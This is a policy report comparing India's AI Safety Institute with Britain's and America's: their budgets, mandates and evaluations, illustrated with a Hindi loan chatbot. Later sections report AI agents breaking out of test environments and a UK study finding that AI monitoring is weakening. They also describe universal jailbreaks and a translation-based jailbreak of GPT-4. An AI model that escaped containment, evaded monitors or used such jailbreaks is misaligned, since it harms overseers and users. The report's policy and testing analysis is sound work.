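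India has been more active at summits and the UN. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits to take place in the Global South. According to the Press Information Bureau, more than 100 countries took part in its seven working groups, one of which covered safe and trusted AI. The summit led to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments and a guidance note on AI governance, according to an exam-preparation site's summary of a government release (SuperKalam, 2026). India could present these as results of its hosting, but no change in the institute's role or in India's relationship to the network is known to have followed.

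Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, spoke for India at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reported that he called for closing the capacity gaps that keep poorer countries from participating meaningfully in AI governance. His role fits the Guidelines, which leave AI diplomacy to the foreign ministry. The institute would contribute technical work by comparing test methods with other institutes, running joint tests and bringing Indian-language results to the discussion.

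Indian officials clearly want a larger say in AI safety rules. After the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, Shrivastava argued that India and other countries should be part of the consultations. An opinion article in Hindustan Times on 1 October warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world. India would have a stronger case for being included if the institute had test results to share.

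### Illustration: a Hindi loan chatbot

An example shows how the tasks are meant to fit together. Suppose a bank uses a Hindi chatbot to screen applicants for small loans. The chatbot sends promising applicants to a loan officer and asks the others for more documents. Several women complain that it turned them away although men with similar incomes passed the screening.

The women would first use the bank's complaints system, which the committee wanted to be available in several languages. The bank could also report the problem confidentially to the incident database, but the committee did not want to make that compulsory. Raju and Ravindran (2025), in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, proposed requiring organisations that use AI to report incidents and allowing citizens to report them too. Compulsory reporting matters in this case because a bank has little reason to volunteer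 evidence that it may have discriminated.

Suppose the report reaches the institute, which asks a partner university to investigate. The researchers write 1,000 loan requests in a man's voice and 1,000 in a woman's, with identical incomes, debts and credit histories. Even without names, the verb form in a Hindi sentence like "I want to take out a loan" usually reveals the speaker's gender. A test translated from English could easily miss this cue. If the chatbot sent 62% of the men's requests to a loan officer and 50% of the women's, the gap would be 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But the researchers can run this test only if the bank gives them access or the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) makes it do so.

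The institute could then write up the method as a draft standard for other lenders, specifying how to match the requests, how many to send and how to report the gap. BIS or TEC could publish it as a voluntary standard. Someone would also have to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and the RBI is better placed to do this because it is partly a policy question. The institute could also add a note on the law, because the Guidelines' list of laws against discrimination by AI covers hiring but not lending.

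The RBI's 2022 rules on digital lending already require transparency and accountability in automated decisions. The RBI could tell the bank to fix the chatbot, order an audit or consider a penalty. It could also be lenient, since its expert committee recommended tolerance for first-time or one-off errors by AI systems. The institute could explain why a 12-point gap across 2,000 requests does not look like a one-off error, but the RBI would decide. If the RBI wrote the test into its rules for lenders, the bank would have to run it. Until then, the bank could ignore the institute's findings and keep using the chatbot.

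## How does the institute compare with its British and American counterparts?

The British and American institutes test some frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, before companies release them. The IndiaAI Safety Institute has not published a test of any model. None of the three can compel a company to cooperate, so this difference comes mainly from staff, money and agreements with developers. Britain and the United States also concentrate on the dangerous abilities and security weaknesses of frontier models, while India's Guidelines put more weight on harm to the people who use AI or are affected by it. In autumn 2026, officials and commentators in India were debating how much the country should worry about frontier models that it does not build.

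### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's science and technology ministry had one AI researcher in June 2023, when Ian Hogarth arrived to lead the work that became the British institute. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). It had also tested a frontier model before release and published Inspect, free software for running safety tests.

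The British institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted it to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on freedom of speech.

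The UK's AI Security Institute calls itself the world's largest government team researching AI safety and security. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It tests models before and after release and helps developers strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

### The American centre

The American body has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main contact in government for AI testing. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Does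 the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a White House campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", which the latest name fits.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the American centre's current mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines rival countries' AI systems, including for back doors, and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

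The US centre has lacked a permanent head since July 2026. In April, the government hired and fired one director within days, the Associated Press reported (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

### The three bodies side by side

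| | IndiaAI Safety Institute | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | January 2025 | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Legal basis | No founding order found | Research organisation within a ministry | Unit of a standards agency; a House committee backed a bill to put it into law |
| Yearly budget | No separate figure; the whole safety pillar averages about ₹4 crore (under $0.5 million) | About $80 million | $10 million |
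| Technical staff | No staff list found | More than 30 in May 2024; no current figure found | No figure found |
| Access to unreleased models | None found | Yes, voluntary | Yes, voluntary |
| Main subject | Harm in use, bias, Indian languages and conditions | Abilities, safeguards and control of frontier models | National security risks and foreign AI |
| Published work | None found; the pillar funds 13 projects | Test results, research papers, software, benchmarks | Model evaluations until mid-2026; guidance on testing |
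| Enforcement powers | None | None | None |

The British budget in the table is derived from the Associated Press report, which puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's funding. On these figures, Britain spends more than 160 times as much each year as India's safety pillar, and the United States more than 20 times as much. The comparison is rough because India's figure dates from before the institute's announcement, and the IndiaAI Mission pays for computing power from a separate, much larger budget. Still, ₹4 crore a year would not pay for a team like the one Britain assembled within a year.

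Legal status explains less of the difference between the institutes. The British institute did its early testing as part of a ministry, without regulatory powers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved a bill in June 2026 to write the American centre into law and authorise its funding. By then the centre had been testing models for well over a year.

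A law could help protect the institute's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff at the American centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others hoped the connection would bring the centre more prominence and money. India's institute could face similar pressure from MeitY, which also funds Indian AI models. Formally constituting the institute might give it staff and a budget, but wouldn't necessarily protect its findings.

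Access to unreleased models depends on agreements with developers. The American centre announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still-unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what a model could do for someone who got around its protections.

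The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August. The centre does seem to have stopped publishing reports on particular models, but not all of its work. The latest assessment on its web page covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. However, NIST has since published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. It is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which usually means how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful.

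### Two recent evaluations

In April 2026 the American centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* compares it with American models on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The testers chose the benchmarks in advance so that they could not pick them to suit the results. They also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that they were running the model properly.

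The largest gaps were on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. One of these tests, PortBench, is a private test in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, the scores were much closer, at 90% and 96%.

To combine the benchmarks, the centre borrowed a method from exam scoring. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

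p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The centre converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

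Overall, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Going by DeepSeek's own figures, it had seemed to match models only two months old. A government deciding how seriously to take a new model would want to know this and could not have learned it from the developer. But the evaluation measured ability and cost, not bias or performance in Indian languages, so an Indian bank could not use it to find out whether the model treats Hindi-speaking customers fairly.

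The British institute's most recent major study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), examines whether people can still catch an AI agent that misbehaves. This matters because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that agents sometimes don't. Developers often use a second AI model as a monitor, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block a harmful step. The study tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible during pre-release tests of frontier models. Many of them are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The institute had warned in May that the foundations of this oversight would probably erode unless someone acted.

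An earlier British result was more encouraging. The UK institute's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

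Both British findings depended on repeated tests by a team that could compare one generation of models with the next. Project grants to Indian universities could produce good individual studies, but such a series would be hard to build without a permanent team.

### How different are the mandates?

On paper, the institutes differ in emphasis. Three of the six risk categories in India's Guidelines would be familiar in Britain and the United States: malicious use, loss of control and threats to national security.

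British researchers also study AI in use. In its 2024 progress report, the British institute acknowledged that many risks come partly from the setting in which people use a model. In June 2026 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, published RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked, in text and speech and in five languages. An Indian institute could reasonably have produced something similar for phone scams. The American centre has an agreement to support evaluations of AI that federal agencies buy, and this work is also closer to everyday use than its mandate suggests.

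The institute differs more sharply from its British and American counterparts in the work it does. India's 13 funded projects deal mostly with bias and deepfakes, and none is known to involve an unreleased frontier model. Caste bias and farming advice in regional languages are unlikely to become priorities for the counterparts, so India has good reason to keep its own focus, whatever it decides about frontier models.

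### Does India need to test frontier models?

The argument became more urgent in 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and into outside systems. The Hindustan Times opinion article of 1 October urged India to get its own institute, like Britain's, to test models for risk and develop the science of measuring them. Otherwise, it warned, India would "inherit" other countries' answers on AI safety. In August, Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) had called for stronger evaluation because frontier AI was becoming an operational and geopolitical risk.

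Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired both committees behind the Guidelines, also wants more checks. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, he and Joshi (2026) blamed the agents' behaviour on unchecked training runs and called for independent checks of AI systems and tiered rules on access. This seems to go further than the Guidelines, which did not make testing before deployment a general requirement.

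IT ministry sources told the Press Trust of India on 21 September that India aimed to build applications and models that work for its people, not necessarily frontier models. They saw no reason to pause research because "We are not at the frontier end of it," as they said in Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India than the frontier.

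These positions conflict less than they seem to, because reporters had asked the ministry whether India should slow its AI work, not whether it should test foreign models. A country that declines to build frontier models can still depend on them. The same sources accepted that an AI agent acting beyond its task could count as a cyber incident, and organisations must already report cyber incidents.

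Others wanted evaluation designed around India's own use of AI. Aneja (2026) argued in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* that India's opportunity was to make AI useful to people rather than to build the most advanced model, and that India needed to measure AI's effects properly. Industry experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) wanted a framework suited to India's languages, scale and applications. They were responding to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that President Trump and leading technology companies signed on 29 September.

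The best argument against copying the British institute in full is that India would be repeating work Britain already does. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is about as dangerous in India as in Britain, and British testers already have the staff and access to look for that danger. India could instead spend its limited money on risks that no one else is measuring.

But relying on foreign tests has drawbacks. The American centre's silence since the summer shows that a government can stop sharing results, and foreign tests may also miss failures in Indian languages. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of them by trying several languages. GPT-4 is now obsolete and newer models may be much safer,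 but confirming this would require testing them in languages such as Santali or Bhojpuri.

A small permanent team would therefore be worth having even if India never tried to match Britain. It could check whether foreign safeguards work in Indian languages, test AI agents on copies of Indian payment or government systems, and advise ministers on what the British and American results mean for India.

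### What access could India get?

Much of this work needs no special access. The American centre ran DeepSeek V4 on rented cloud processors without needing DeepSeek's cooperation. An Indian team could do the same with any open-weight model, using processors from the IndiaAI Mission. It could also test closed models through companies' public paid services, if the terms of use allowed it. Those tests would show how the closed models treat Indian users, but only after release and with the safeguards in place.

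Earlier or deeper access would require agreements with the developers. India can offer them a very large market, expertise in languages their staff may not speak, and possibly a place on the planned list of approved bidders for government AI projects.

Security would be harder, because a developer that hands over a model without safeguards needs to know who can use it and where. The American agreements allow for testing in classified facilities. India's hub-and-spoke design would spread the work across universities and companies, and a developer would probably refuse to send such a model to all of them. It would be more likely to accept a single secure site at the hub with a few vetted staff. The universities and companies could still write test questions and analyse results without handling the model.

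India could also work through other institutes. In May 2026 Britain's institute agreed to share research findings and good testing practice with Australia's, which the Australian government had announced only six months earlier. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on cooperation in June. No similar agreement with the Indian institute is publicly known. Such a partnership could teach Indian testers the methods, but it would not give India access to the models, because the developers' agreements are with particular governments.

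India could instead require access by law, perhaps through the regulations that the IT minister has promised. It would then have to deal with the American centre, which is also responsible for opposing foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. Developers could also delay a model's release in India instead of complying. A voluntary agreement with one or two companies, limited at first to tests in Indian languages, would be easier to obtain. The institute could start negotiating one as soon as it had a team to run the tests.
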